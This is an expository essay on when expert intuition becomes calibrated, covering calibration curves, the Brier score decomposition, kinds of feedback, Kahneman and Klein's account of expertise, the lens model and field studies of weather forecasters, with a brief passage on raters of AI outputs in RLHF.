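# Outcome feedback and when expert intuition becomes calibrated

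## What calibration is and how it is measured

Calibration is the match between the probabilities people state and how often the things they judge turn out to be true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if rain falls on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Calibration matters to anyone who has to act on an expert's word. A patient deciding about surgery, for example, wants to know both the surgeon's opinion and how often the surgeon is wrong when equally confident.

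Weather forecasters do well on this measure. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), an early review of the research, reports that in the US Weather Bureau's 1967–68 rain forecasts for the period just ahead, the stated probability and the observed frequency differed by only about three percentage points on average. In most other tasks it reviewed, people overestimated how much they knew.

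Professionals can be overconfident too. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a survey of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chances that various statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time. These were quick survey answers, so they measure the officials' intuitions and not the quality of a finished intelligence assessment. Economic forecasters are also overconfident in forecasts they make as part of their work. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reported on a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968, in which the experts were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time.

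Trained people differ in how well they judge how much they know. The best-known explanation is that good intuition needs a predictable environment and prompt, clear feedback. The economists don't easily fit the feedback part of that explanation, since they received regular feedback on their forecasts and stayed overconfident.

### How to read a calibration curve

A single judgment shows almost nothing about calibration. If someone gives a statement a probability of 0.7 and it proves false, the probability may still have been right, because three in ten such statements should be false. But if someone gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, as in an example from Lichtenstein and colleagues, the probabilities are badly wrong. Researchers therefore look at many judgments together, usually by drawing a calibration curve. They collect judgments whose answers they know or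 will soon know, and group them by stated probability, such as 0.60 to 0.69. For each group, they plot the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of statements that proved true on the vertical axis.

A perfectly calibrated person's points lie on the diagonal. Overconfidence means that stated confidence exceeds the share of judgments that prove right, and underconfidence is the reverse. Overconfidence puts points below the diagonal on the right half of the graph and above it on the left half. This is because someone who gives a statement a 10% chance is 90% sure that it is false, and is overconfident if more than 10% of such statements are true. Friedman found both patterns. Statements that officials rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time, and the whole curve was much flatter than the diagonal. The gap was larger at the high end of the probability scale (33 percentage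 points) than at the low end (22), which Friedman interprets as a particular tendency to believe false statements.

Some of the scatter around the diagonal is luck. Bickel and Kim, in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, allow for this with a standard formula. If the true chance is f and there are N forecasts, then 99% of the time the observed frequency will fall within

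f ± 2.576 × √(f(1 − f)/N)

Even if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the share of their 70% forecasts that come true will vary by chance. About 99% of the time, that share will fall between 69% and 71% for 10,000 forecasts, between 58% and 82% for 100, and between 48% and 92% for 30. A professional who makes 30 comparable judgments a year could therefore be quite badly calibrated and unable to tell after twelve months, even with perfect records.

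Researchers often make up for the shortage of data by pooling many people's answers. But if a test has only a few questions and several of them are misleading (are potatoes native to Ireland or Bolivia?), a whole group can look overconfident because of the questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues therefore recommend using many questions. Friedman's surveys drew on more than 250, and the overconfidence appeared in virtually every subset of them, so misleading questions are unlikely to explain it.

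### Resolution and the Brier score

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a city where it rains on half of all days, someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. This forecaster lacks resolution, which some researchers call discrimination. Resolution is how far a judge's probabilities separate cases that turn out differently.

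The usual way to score both qualities at once is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in weather forecasting in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always saying 50% gives exactly 0.25.

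As an example, three forecasters each give a probability of rain for 100 days, and it rains on 50 of them. Forecaster A says 0.9 on 50 days, and it rains on 45 of those. On the other 50 days A says 0.1, and it rains on 5. A is off by 0.1 on 90 days, a squared error of 0.01 each time, and off by 0.9 on 10 days, a squared error of 0.81 each time. The squared errors add up to 9, and dividing by 100 gives a score of 0.09. Forecaster B says 0.5 every day and scores 0.25. Forecaster C sees the same signs as A but says 1 when A says 0.9 and 0 when A says 0.1. C is exactly right on 90 days and completely wrong on 10, for a score of 0.10.

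The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas. Group the forecasts by the probability stated. Let pₖ be the probability in group k, nₖ the number of forecasts in it, oₖ the share of them on which the event happened, and ō the share over all N forecasts (the base rate). Then:

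- reliability = Σ (nₖ/N) × (oₖ − pₖ)², the average squared distance from the diagonal of the calibration curve
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) × (oₖ − ō)², the average squared distance of the groups from the base rate
- uncertainty = ō × (1 − ō), which depends only on the events and is the score of someone who always states the base rate

"Reliability" is a misleading name, since this part measures miscalibration and a high value is bad. The parts for the three forecasters are as follows.

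| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (says 0.9 or 0.1) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| B (always says 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C (says 1 or 0) | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only A knows anything about the weather. C knows as much as A but is overconfident. Replacing C's forecasts of 1 with 0.9 and forecasts of 0 with 0.1 would correct this. Siegert shows that the reliability term equals the amount by which such a correction would lower the score, here 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01.

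C still beats B easily, so a mildly overconfident expert can be far more useful than a calibrated one whose forecasts don't separate likely events from unlikely ones. Severe overconfidence does much more damage, because the penalty grows with the square of the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. When Friedman's officials said 90% and were right 57% of the time, those judgments scored about 0.35 on average, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% each time. The officials did have some resolution, since the statements they rated 90% likely were true much more often than the ones they rated 10% likely, but their overconfidence cancelled out its value.

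Squaring the gap also removes the incentive to exaggerate. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 1 gives 0.30, and lower scores are better. In general, stating q when one believes p raises the expected score by (q − p)². Statisticians call a score with this property "strictly proper" (Siegert, 2013). If the gap were not squared, stating 0.7 would give an expected score of 0.42 and stating 1 would give 0.30, so the forecaster would do better by pretending to be certain. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, gives this as a reason not to score forecasts by the unsquared gap.

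The reliability term in the three-part split does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so one has to look at the curve to see which it is. For example, an underconfident forecaster who said 0.8 and 0.2 in place of A's 0.9 and 0.1 would get the same 0.01 as C. The split also works best for repeated forecasts of one kind of event. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that a base rate is meaningful for rainy days but not for "the first answer listed" across questions about elections, stock prices and epidemics. Much professional judgment is more like that mix of questions than like forecasting daily rain.

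### Kinds of feedback

Outcome feedback means learning what happened in the case one judged. The forecaster finds out whether it rained, and the surgeon reads the pathology report. Goodwin, Önkal-Atay and colleagues (2003) call it the simplest form of feedback and distinguish it from performance feedback, which gives forecasters a measure of how well they have been doing. A calibration curve of one's own forecasts would count as performance feedback. Benson and Önkal, in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, separate feedback about calibration from feedback about resolution, which makes sense because A, B and C would each need different feedback.

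Cognitive feedback is information about how cues relate to outcomes or to one's own judgments. A cue is an observable piece of information used to make a judgment, such as a falling barometer. A weather forecaster gets outcome feedback when she learns that it stayed dry yesterday, and cognitive feedback when she learns that she treats a falling barometer as a nearly certain sign of rain, though it rains on six in ten such days. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, divide cognitive feedback into information about the task, information about the judge's own way of judging, and information about how well the two fit. In an experiment reported in *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Castellan, 1972), participants predicted events from cues, learned the outcomes, and occasionally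 received additional messages. Some gave the percentage of correct answers, while others gave figures for how closely each cue was associated with the event or with the participant's own responses.

The second message is much easier to learn from. Hogarth and colleagues (1991) emphasize in *Learning from Feedback* that an outcome on its own mixes information about how the task works with information about how well the person is doing. A forecaster who was wrong yesterday has to work out whether the rule was bad or the day was unusual.

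Outcome feedback shows whether a judgment was correct, so a colleague's agreement or a supervisor's opinion doesn't qualify. If two radiologists both call a shadow on a scan harmless, each has learned only what the other thinks. A biopsy, or the patient's health some years later, would show whether they were right. A supervisor who overrules a trainee may know better, and the trainee may learn a great deal, but the trainee learns to match the supervisor, mistakes included. If a whole department shares a false belief, its members can grow more confident with every case they agree on without becoming more accurate.

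Outcome feedback can also fail in several ways of its own:

- The outcome never arrives, as when an emergency doctor sends a patient home and hears nothing more.
- It arrives late, when the person has forgotten the reasons for the judgment.
- It is ambiguous, because a sound judgment can end badly through bad luck and a poor one can end well.
- It is selective, as when an employer sees how the hired applicants perform and never sees the rejected ones at work.
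- The judgment alters it, as when a bank expects a firm to fail, calls in its loan, and the firm fails.

### People who rate AI outputs

Raters are people who score or compare the outputs of AI systems. Typically a rater reads a request and two answers from a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and marks which answer is better and perhaps by how much. Developers use these choices for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that raters prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then use raters' choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. Lambert notes that the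 answer a rater chooses only has to be better than the alternative, and both can be wrong. For some tasks, such as many mathematics problems, a program can check the answer and developers can train on the result. But someone who asks which laptop to buy learns whether the advice was good only after using the laptop, and by then the rater has moved on. RLHF relies mostly on immediate ratings, as Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *RLHS*, so raters usually work without outcome feedback and have to predict an answer's consequences. In experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people learned to rely more on accurate AI assistants than on inaccurate ones only when they found out the correct answers.

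## Theories of when experience teaches good judgment

The best-known account of when professional intuition deserves trust is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgments went wrong, while Klein had mostly studied experienced people whose intuitions were right. They concluded that skilled intuition develops when the environment offers valid cues and the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn them. These conditions explain skill fairly well but calibration only in part, because an expert can have either one without the other.

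### Two research traditions

Klein's tradition, naturalistic decision making, studies experienced people at work. It grew out of research on chess. Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly see the most promising moves, while mediocre players often don't consider them. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on the board. In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues asked how the commanders of firefighting crews choose a plan when they have no time to compare plans. The researchers expected commanders to weigh two options, but most considered only one. A commander thought of a plan that suited the kind of fire, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if it seemed likely to work. If it didn't, the commander modified it or turned to the next most plausible plan.

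Kahneman's tradition, heuristics and biases, studies mental shortcuts and the systematic errors they cause. Its skepticism about experts goes back to Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies comparing human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

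The two traditions also hold experts to different standards. Naturalistic researchers usually identify experts by asking their colleagues, and compare professionals with the best people in their field. Researchers in Kahneman's tradition prefer to compare them with a statistical model that makes the best possible use of the same information. An experienced clinician may judge better than a novice but worse than a formula, and so pass only the first test. Neither test assesses calibration, because neither measures how confident the expert was.

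### Intuition as recognition

Kahneman and Klein both accept Simon's account of skilled intuition, in which a cue in the situation brings stored information to mind, and that information provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote in 1992. A nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill is doing the same kind of thing as someone who notices that a friend looks tired, and neither may be able to list the signs. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues they used. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

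The two conditions follow from the idea that skilled intuition is recognition. There must be something to recognize, and the person must have learned to recognize it. An environment has high validity if stable relationships link identifiable cues to later events or to the results of possible actions. For example, there are probably signs that a burning building is about to collapse, but public information probably doesn't indicate how a particular stock will do, because if it did, the price would already reflect it. An environment can have high validity and still be very uncertain. Skilled poker players lose many hands, but practice still improves their ability to spot favorable bets.

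An adequate opportunity to learn means prolonged practice with feedback that is rapid and unequivocal. The amount of practice needed varies greatly. A child needs few examples to tell dogs from cats, while Chase and Simon estimated that becoming a chess master takes 10,000 hours. The cues may exist but nobody has had the chance to learn them, as when firefighters enter a skyscraper whose steel has unexpectedly lost its heat shielding.

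People have intuitions even when these conditions don't hold. Suppose Julie, who is about to graduate, read fluently at age four. Most people asked to guess her grade average immediately think of one as impressive as her early reading. They have answered an easier question, how precocious she was, and used that answer to predict her grades. But early reading is only weakly related to later grades. If the correlation were 0.3 and Julie's reading was two standard deviations above average, the best guess would put her grades only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above average. Two standard deviations would be the best guess only if the correlation were perfect.

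Kahneman and Klein argue that people can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill or is a mistaken guess. They also argue that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on its quality, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat the same point can produce great confidence. They advise evaluating an intuition by looking at the environment and the person's history of learning that environment, and disregarding how sure the person feels.

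That advice can't apply to all stated confidence. The Weather Bureau's rain forecasters were well calibrated, so their stated confidence was very informative. But someone hearing a confident forecast for the first time can't tell whether the forecaster is well calibrated without a record of past forecasts or some knowledge of how the forecaster learned.

### Shanteau's lists and fractionated expertise

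Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that others had identified these conditions before them. Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that psychologists disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds. Decision researchers had mainly studied people who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mainly studied people who work on static problems, such as physicists. In Shanteau's theory, competence depends on knowledge of the domain, psychological traits, cognitive skills, decision strategies and a suitable task. He argued that researchers had paid too little attention to the task.

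Shanteau found evidence of expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. The tasks at which experts did well tended to have predictable outcomes and good feedback, and to involve things that stay the same while the expert examines them, such as a soil sample, unlike a patient in therapy. However, Shanteau looked for these features after sorting the occupations, so the lists suggest what matters but don't test it.

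Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise", meaning that a professional is skilled at some tasks and much less skilled at others. They believe that most professions are like this. Auditors may be good at judging hard figures such as accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be able to judge whether a company's products will sell but not whether its shares are underpriced.

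Fractionation leads to overconfidence when experts carry confidence earned on one task over to another. An analyst who gets plenty of feedback on short-term judgments about a company may feel just as sure about long-term ones, for which feedback is slow, sparse and ambiguous. Kahneman was most interested in such cases, while Klein was more interested in experts who notice that a situation is unfamiliar, such as a physician who realizes that a patient's symptoms fit no known pattern. Klein also observed that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence. Kahneman and Klein suggest that these professionals learn where their expertise ends from standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. They offer this as an impression from Klein's fieldwork, without calibration data.

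### When experience misleads

Long experience often fails to produce skill even where valid cues exist. In 1980, the psychologist Berndt Brehmer gave an influential explanation based on how people learn about uncertain relationships. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, cite his work as showing that people approach tasks with simplified expectations about how they work, and that outcome feedback doesn't help them in complex, uncertain tasks. For example, suppose the best possible rule for diagnosing a disease is right in seven cases out of ten. Even with prompt and accurate feedback, a doctor who expects a good rule to work every time will see three failures in ten as a reason to drop it. The doctor then tries another rule, which also fails sometimes, and may keep switching for years.

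Robin Hogarth added that experience itself can be misleading, and in 2001 introduced the terms "kind" and "wicked" for learning environments. Feedback is accurate and plentiful in a kind environment, and poor, misleading or missing in a wicked one. Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked environment is a physician who felt patients' tongues with unwashed hands and predicted typhoid, which the examination then gave them.

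Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, made the distinction more precise by asking how well the cases a person learned from match the cases the person now has to judge. Their example is a manager who uses a test to choose job applicants.

| Match between past experience and present task | Hiring example | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Test scores predict job performance perfectly | Kind |
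| Exact apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly | Kind |
| Experience leaves out some cases | The manager never sees low scorers at work | Wicked |
| Experience includes cases that no longer occur | High scorers have stopped applying, and the manager doesn't know | Wicked |
| Partial overlap, with systematic distortion | New hires get special help that raises their performance | Wicked |
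| No overlap | The manager judges by looks, which are unrelated to performance | Wicked |

An environment with a lot of random error still counts as kind, although Hogarth and colleagues point out that predictions there can be even worse than in some wicked environments. Random errors tend to average out as cases accumulate, but in a wicked environment, a manager who never sees low scorers at work can hire for thirty years without learning how they would have done.

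Feedback can be accurate even when a task is completely unpredictable. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel gets immediate, accurate feedback and can learn from it how often each number comes up, though not how to predict the next one. Larrick and Feiler (2015) therefore seem to go too far when they write, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

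### The lens model

Egon Brunswik's lens model, which dates from the 1950s, gives "validity" an exact meaning. It treats the judgment and the true outcome as two separate functions of the same cues. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, illustrate it with a study in which physicians looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and estimated how long each patient would live. A researcher can fit one formula that predicts actual survival from features of the slides, and another that predicts the physician's estimate from the same features. Each formula multiplies every cue by a weight and adds up the results. The physician's accuracy is then

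r = G·Re·Rs + C·√((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

The terms are all correlations:

- r, achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- Re, environmental predictability, is the correlation between the outcomes and the formula that best predicts them from the cues. This is the validity of the environment, as far as the measured cues go.
- Rs, consistency, is the correlation between the judgments and the formula that best describes the judge. It is low if the judge treats similar cases differently.
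- G, matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high if the judge gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the outcomes and of the judgments that the formulas leave unexplained. It can be positive if the judge uses information that the researchers didn't measure, or combines cues in a useful way that a weighted sum can't capture.

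The equation comes from splitting outcomes and judgments each into a part that the cues predict and a remainder. If outcomes and judgments each have a variance of 1, the predicted parts have variances Re² for outcomes and Rs² for judgments, and the remainders have variances 1 − Re² and 1 − Rs². The remainders are uncorrelated with the cues, so r is the sum of two covariances. The covariance between the predicted parts is G·Re·Rs, and the covariance between the remainders is the term with C.

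A judge with good knowledge (G = 0.9) and fair consistency (Rs = 0.8) in a moderately predictable environment (Re = 0.6), with C = 0, would have an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.43. Perfect knowledge and consistency would raise this only to 0.60, because the cues contain no more information than that. In an environment where Re is 0.9, the same imperfect judge would reach 0.65 and look like a much better expert without knowing any more.

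Re is a strict ceiling on accuracy only if the judge can use nothing beyond a weighted sum of the measured cues. If C were 0.3 in the first case, the second term would add 0.3 × √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.14 and raise accuracy to 0.58.

The equation also explains why a formula fitted to an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert. Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians use personality test profiles to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. A formula uses the clinician's weights but applies them the same way every time, so Rs becomes 1. For the judge above, this would raise accuracy from 0.43 to 0.54.

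Low validity therefore limits accuracy almost by definition. Kahneman and Klein also claim that people develop skill only where validity is high. Testing this requires separating the judge's contribution (G × Rs) from the environment's predictability (Re). Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model results for 259 task environments. On average, predictability (Re) was 0.79, matching (G) 0.81, consistency (Rs) 0.80 and achievement 0.55. Across environments, neither matching nor consistency was related to predictability (correlations of −0.01 and 0.08). People used the cues about as well in noisy environments as in predictable ones. *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), the published version, covers 249 environments from 86 papers and reaches the same conclusion.

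The field studies give the claim more support. Across their 45 environments, judges were more consistent where outcomes were more predictable (a correlation of 0.52), and the product of matching and consistency also rose with predictability (0.35). Field studies are probably the better test, since laboratory tasks often used two or three unrelated cues and gave participants about a hundred trials to learn them. But these correlations are between average results from very different tasks, so something other than predictability may explain them. Kaufmann and colleagues also warn that earlier analyses of this kind didn't correct for measurement error, which probably biased their estimates.

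Other results in the same analysis fit less well with the idea that experience and feedback are enough. Experts applied their weights more consistently than novices but didn't choose better weights, once Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences between tasks. In studies where participants had a chance to learn, information about how cues related to outcomes improved performance, but there was no evidence that outcome feedback did.

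### Skill without calibration, and calibration without skill

The lens model equation doesn't measure overconfidence because it uses correlations, which stay the same if a judge moves every estimate twice as far from the average. In the earlier example of 100 days of weather, forecasters A and C both have a correlation of 0.8 with the actual rain, but only A is calibrated. Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right only about 70% of the time. An expert could have excellent cues, weight them well, use them consistently and still be overconfident.

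The reverse is possible too, as with forecaster B, who said 50% every day. Someone who always states the base rate can be calibrated even where nothing can be predicted, so calibration doesn't require high validity, though accuracy does. Unpredictable economies may therefore explain why the economic forecasters described earlier were so rarely right, but not why they were overconfident, since they could have stated lower confidence.

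In Kahneman and Klein's account, valid cues make skill possible and practice turns them into accurate judgments, while fractionated expertise and the unreliability of confidence concern whether people know their limits. Feedback matters for both. To improve their judgments, people need to learn which cues went with which outcomes, which is hard to work out from single cases in a noisy environment. To become calibrated, it can be enough for them to count how often they were right when, say, 70% sure, and adjust. The count has to come from a representative set of cases, so calibration depends more on whether the environment is kind than on whether it is predictable. The cases also need to resemble the next one to be judged. Gideon Keren proposed a similar condition after studying bridge players, that the items should be related to each other.

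Unpredictable environments do make calibration harder in practice, because luck can look like skill. If 1,000 people each make ten predictions by tossing a coin, about 55 of them will get at least eight right. Kahneman and Klein note that people with such lucky records are prone to an illusion of skill, and that the financial industry offers many examples. Accurate statistics may not correct the illusion. Kahneman, for example, stayed confident in his assessments of officer candidates after figures from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless.

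### Can validity be judged independently of the experts?

Explaining experts' success by the validity of their environment is circular if their success is the only evidence of that validity. Kahneman and Klein's definition of validity avoids this in principle because it refers to relationships between cues and events, which a researcher can measure without consulting an expert, as lens model studies do when they estimate Re. Weather forecasting shows that this can work. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) compared forecasts of temperature and precipitation, and found that differences between the two tasks could account for differences in the forecasts. Task predictability was an excellent indicator of forecast accuracy, and the tasks differed much more than the forecasters did.

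Kahneman and Klein don't always keep to their definition. Philip Tetlock had found that highly educated experts made long-term political forecasts no better than untrained newspaper readers did. Kahneman and Klein take the consistency of this failure as a sign that the environment makes the task impossible. But the experts might have failed because they used poor methods or had learned from poor feedback. Kahneman and Klein also argue, independently, that history can depend on accidents as small as the sex of the embryos that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao. This makes it plausible that nobody could forecast the course of a century, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could forecast the next five years.

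Evidence for high validity is easier to get than evidence for low validity. One formula that predicts new cases well shows that useful cues exist, but a formula that fails may only have left out the right cues. A researcher who had studied infections in newborns using only the published signs would have missed other signs that nurses were using, and so underestimated how predictable the infections were. In that case the nurses' success led researchers to the cues, which isn't circular as long as someone then checks the cues against later diagnoses. A claim that an environment has no validity is always more tentative. It becomes convincing only after many different methods have failed to predict outcomes, or when there is a separate reason to expect failure, as there is for stock prices.

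The learning condition is harder to define. Kahneman and Klein say that valid cues and good feedback will eventually produce skill "in individuals of sufficient talent", but they don't say how much practice, feedback or talent is enough. They also describe baseball scouts who had ample opportunity to learn and still gave too much weight to players' looks. A defender of the account could always reply that the scouts' feedback was too slow or that they weren't talented enough. To test the account, researchers would have to measure how predictable a task is and how good its feedback is before looking at how well the experts do. Calibration is easier to check because it requires only a record of stated probabilities and outcomes, even if nobody knows how predictable the environment is.

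## Field studies of weather forecasters and bridge players

The Travelers Weather Service began issuing chances of rain in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1955, and government forecasters in Los Angeles and San Francisco followed within two years, according to Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*. The government's forecasting service, now the National Weather Service, adopted the practice nationwide in 1965. Its forecasters learn within a day or two whether it rained. Bridge players also judge chances repeatedly, and they see the result of each deal within minutes. Both groups get the prompt, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein ask for, but amateur bridge players are poorly calibrated. Comparing them with forecasters and expert players helps to show what else calibration requires.

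### Rain and temperature forecasts

Much of the evidence on forecasters comes from Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who split the Brier score into its parts, and Robert Winkler of Indiana University's business school. *Subjective probability forecasting experiments in meteorology* describes three experiments they ran at four Weather Service offices in the early 1970s.

One of these took place in St. Louis from November 1972 to March 1973, with 14 forecasters. On each of 257 shifts, the forecaster on duty considered three coming 12-hour periods and answered four questions about each:

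- How likely is measurable rain or snow (at least 0.01 inches) at a typical point in the metropolitan area? This is what a public rain forecast officially means.
- How likely is it at each of five particular rain gauges?
- What share of the area will get some?
- How likely is it somewhere in the area, meaning at one or more of 20 gauges?

Winkler and Murphy collected 771 sets of answers and found them quite reliable on the first three questions. On the fourth, the forecasters' average probability was considerably lower than the actual frequency of rain or snow somewhere in the area.

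Feedback is one plausible reason. The Weather Service normally observed rain at a single official gauge, so the forecasters had years of results for one point and few for the area as a whole. The fourth question was familiar to forecasters. In a survey of almost 700 of them, 36% preferred to define a rain probability as the chance of rain somewhere in the area, nearly as many as the 40% who preferred the official definition. But the question is also harder. If two points each have a 30% chance of rain and the chances are independent, the chance of rain at one or the other is 51%. Rain at neighboring points tends to come together, so the forecaster has to judge where between 30% and 51% the right answer lies.

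In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler (1974) had four Denver forecasters, with an average of 26 years' experience, give ranges for the day's high and the night's low. Two of them chose ranges to match set probabilities. Each first named a temperature that the actual one was equally likely to be above or below. They then split the temperatures below that point into two equally likely parts, split the lower part again, and did the reverse above it. This produced one range that should contain the actual temperature 50% of the time and a wider one that should contain it 75% of the time. Over 132 forecasts, the ranges contained it 45.5% and 73.5% of the time. Chance alone could have moved either figure by about ten points, so the results are consistent with perfect calibration but also with a moderate error.

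The other two forecasters instead took ranges exactly 5°F and 9°F wide, centered on their best estimate, and gave the probability that the temperature would fall inside. Their probabilities were considerably too high on average. Fixing the width may make the task harder, but only two people used each method, so the difference could equally come from the forecasters themselves. One of the two overconfident forecasters also predicted temperatures that were 1.5°F too low on average, which none of the others did.

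The Weather Service didn't give the public temperature ranges with probabilities, so the Denver forecasters can't have had years of feedback on them. They prepared with a meeting, written instructions and some practice forecasts. But every working day they had seen how far their ordinary temperature forecasts missed, which is most of what someone needs to know to choose a range. The St. Louis forecasters had no equivalent experience of how often it rained somewhere in the area.

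In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from experiments and everyday forecasts that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities for rain and for high and low temperatures. The Weather Bureau's 1967–68 rain forecasts fit that conclusion.

Bickel, Floehr and Kim's *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011) reported less favorable results from a much larger sample. It compared 1.4 million Weather Service rain forecasts from 2008–10, made one to three days ahead, with observations at 734 stations. The forecasts were too low on average. From October to March, the average stated chance of rain was 18.6%, but rain fell in 21.8% of the periods. From April to September, the figures were 17.4% and 21.9%. Most of the individual probabilities failed a statistical test of calibration.

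That test is very strict with so much data. Forecasters who say 20% on 50,000 independent occasions fail it if it rains on 21% of them. Some of the shortfall may also come from how the Weather Service displayed its forecasts. Its website never showed a 0% chance and usually left out 10% chances too, and Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as zero. If a quarter of all forecasts were hidden 10% chances, counting them as zero would lower the average forecast by 2.5 percentage points, more than half of the gap in either season. The forecasts were still informative, since one day ahead in the cooler months their Brier score was 47% lower than that from always stating the base rate.

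### What forecasters have besides feedback

Forecasters have to state a numerical probability. Someone who says that rain is "likely" can remember a dry day as consistent with the forecast, but a 70% forecast is grouped with all the other 70% forecasts to see how often it rained. The Denver forecasters had been giving probabilities for an average of nearly six years.

Weather forecasters also start with useful probability estimates. Computer models simulate the atmosphere, and statistical formulas based on past cases turn the models' output into probabilities. By the time of the Denver experiment, forecasters routinely received these estimates for a variety of weather variables. This makes their calibration harder to interpret, because a forecaster who starts from a well-calibrated 60% and rarely moves it by more than ten points will look well calibrated even without much ability to judge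 uncertainty.

Finally, the Weather Service scores its forecasts. *AFOS-Era Verification of Guidance and Local Aviation/Public Weather Forecasts* (Dagostaro and Dallavalle, 1997) was the twenty-third report in a series comparing local offices' forecasts with automated ones. The Service's national Weather Prediction Center has published monthly charts of its forecasters' Brier scores for rain and their improvement over the formulas. These scores are performance feedback, which bridge players don't normally get for their probabilities. Forecasters may have no clear idea of the pattern after seeing two hundred outcomes, but they can tell at once from a tally whether their 30% should have been 20%.

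Forecasters in Pittsburgh had been predicting how much rain would fall on river basins, but a single figure didn't show how far to trust a flood warning. As COMET's *Probabilistic quantitative precipitation forecasting* describes, researchers from the University of Virginia helped them state probabilities for different amounts. To help the forecasters calibrate their judgment, the researchers supplied historical figures for each basin and month, such as the amount that 24-hour rainfall had exceeded in a given share of past cases. They also held workshops and taught the forecasters to read verification statistics. Krzysztofowicz and Sigrest (1999) later checked 6,159 of the Pittsburgh forecasts, from 1990 to 1995, and tracked calibration over time. Such a record can show whether forecasters improved, but not whether outcome feedback was the reason, since they also received historical figures,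 training and scores.

People now contribute less to official forecasts than they did in the 1970s. WPC's charts for 2011 and 2012 show the improvement in rain forecasts only at stations where forecasters had adjusted the automated figure, which implies that they did not change it at others. Local offices now generally start from the National Blend of Models, which combines many computer forecasts and corrects them statistically, and forecasters change it where they see a reason to. Good calibration in a recent official forecast therefore reflects both the forecasters and the software. The older studies reveal more about human judgment, though those forecasters also had some statistical help.

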